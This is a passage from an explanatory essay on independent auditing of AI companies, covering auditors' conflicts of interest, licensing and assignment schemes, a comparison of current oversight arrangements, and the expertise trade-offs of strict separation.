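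Auditors can also become dependent on a client through other business. In 2000, Arthur Andersen earned about $25 million from auditing the energy company Enron and about $27 million from doing other work for it. After Enron collapsed, a 2002 American law barred auditors from selling many kinds of consulting to the companies they audit. An AI auditor could face the same conflict of interest if it also advised its client on safety or resold the client's models. For example, Accenture announced a partnership with Anthropic in December 2025 to help large businesses adopt Anthropic's model, Claude. Accenture's evaluators may be entirely fair, but their employer has an interest in Claude's reputation.

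Share ownership is a harder problem, because AI companies pay many of their staff partly in shares, and former staff are among the people best able to audit those companies. If a former engineer owns $500,000 of shares in the company she is auditing, and a critical report would lower the share price by 4 per cent, publishing it would cost her $20,000. If she owned shares in a rival, she might profit from a harsh report.

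An auditor who owns shares in an AI company can remove the conflict of interest by selling them, which is much easier once the shares trade on a stock exchange, as Anthropic's have since November. If the company is still private, she may have no buyer and would have to stay away from audits of that company and its competitors. A ban on all indirect holdings would go too far, because ordinary index funds own Nvidia, Google's parent company and Meta, and the ban would exclude almost anyone with a pension. A limit on direct holdings, with public disclosure of any below it, would deal with most of the risk.

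### Who licenses the auditor, and who assigns it

Legislators have proposed several ways of choosing auditors. California's Senate Bill 1047, which Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in 2024, would have made developers of the largest models hire an outside auditor every year. Under Senate Bill 813, introduced in California in 2025, the state would have approved private bodies to certify AI models, and certified developers would have received some protection in court.

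Anthropic circulated its own draft bill in Congress, which Politico published in October 2026. The draft would not require evaluators to have a licence, and would let the government block a model only if it persuaded a court that catastrophe was imminent, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (2026). Safety advocates thought it weaker than the main bill already before Congress. Anthropic had an interest in the terms because the law would apply to it.

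Brundage and colleagues instead propose that the evaluation industry set up a programme to accredit auditors, and that policymakers create a nonprofit "auditor of auditors". The government would approve the nonprofit's standards, and the nonprofit could revoke an auditor's accreditation. They model it on the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, which the 2002 law created to supervise the firms that audit American companies.

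Licensing keeps out incompetent auditors, but a company can still choose the most lenient licensed one. Suppose five auditors are all honest but differ in strictness, and would report a certain borderline fault with probabilities of 0.9, 0.8, 0.7, 0.6 and 0.2. If someone else assigns the auditor at random, the chance that the fault is reported is 64 per cent. If the company knows the auditors' habits and chooses the most lenient, the chance is 20 per cent. The other four would also have a reason to become more lenient if they saw who was getting the work.

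Assigning auditors to companies is also difficult when there are so few auditors. A random draw might send specialists in biological weapons to a company whose main weakness is computer security. A public body could draw up a shortlist of suitable auditors for each job and pick from that, but it would need the expertise to judge who is suitable. The government's own testing centre might have that expertise, but using it would give the White House influence over who inspects the companies.

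The table puts the main arrangements to the same five questions.

| Arrangement | Who chooses? | Who pays? | Who can re-measure? | Who can publish? | Who can dismiss? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic | Anthropic invites, METR accepts | METR's donors; Anthropic gives tokens, equipment and workspace | Nobody outside can repeat the full analysis | METR, after Anthropic's redactions | Anthropic can end access |
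| OpenAI's safety staff | OpenAI | OpenAI | Outside evaluators, with OpenAI's permission | Staff, within OpenAI's rules on sensitive information | OpenAI |
| Auditors under the Accord | Each company | Presumably each company | Unclear | Unclear | Presumably each company |
| The system Brundage and colleagues propose | The company, on standard terms that limit shopping around | Undecided; they want alternatives to payment by the company | An "auditor of auditors" reviews quality | Auditor and company, in summary or redacted form | The oversight body can revoke accreditation |

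METR's payment arrangement is stronger than the Accord's appears to be, but the company still controls access in both. The proposal by Brundage and colleagues adds an overseer to discipline bad auditors. This would deter careless work, but an overseer who reads an auditor's files will miss a false figure in the company's records, so someone must also repeat the tests sometimes.

### The cost of keeping auditors at a distance

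Strict separation could produce auditors who have no reason to flatter an AI company but don't know what to ask it. METR wrote that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that its own researchers and Anthropic's were both very unsure how to put it together. Someone outside the field, reading the same files without the staff who produced them, would have done worse. METR also learned some things by talking to Anthropic's researchers. One said that, with AI's help, staff now tried far more ideas, including experiments that had once seemed too slow to set up. Another thought hiring was probably the biggest cause of the speed-up. Evaluators who know the work are more likely to ask the questions that bring out such answers.

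The supply of experts also limits how strict the rules can be. METR's assessment took about two and a half people eleven weeks. Repeating it every quarter at all six companies in the Accord would take about 14 people working full time. Brundage and colleagues want audits to cover four kinds of risk, from deliberate misuse to harm to users' mental health, which would bring the total to about 55 people if each took as long. Surely 55 people in the world could do this, but it is less clear how many would remain if a rule excluded everyone who had worked for an AI company in the past two years, held its shares or shared an office with its staff. The companies would also be trying to hire those who remained, probably for much more money.

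Brundage and colleagues suggest that auditors who lack some expertise should form consortia or subcontract. The same approach could help with conflicts of interest. A former Anthropic engineer could explain to the team how the company's training records work, while colleagues with no ties to Anthropic interpret them and sign the report. She could also lead an audit of a company she has never worked for, although her old Anthropic shares might still give her a financial interest in a competitor. METR did something similar when an unconflicted colleague reviewed the work of the team member with the job offer.

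This division of labour protects better against one person's interests than against an outlook the whole team shares. If everyone on the team trained in the same few laboratories and has friends there, the colleague who signs may share the assumptions of the engineer who explains. A second team with a different background, such as bank examiners or computer security specialists, could look at a sample of the same records. It would understand less of them but would have no reason to take the same things for granted.
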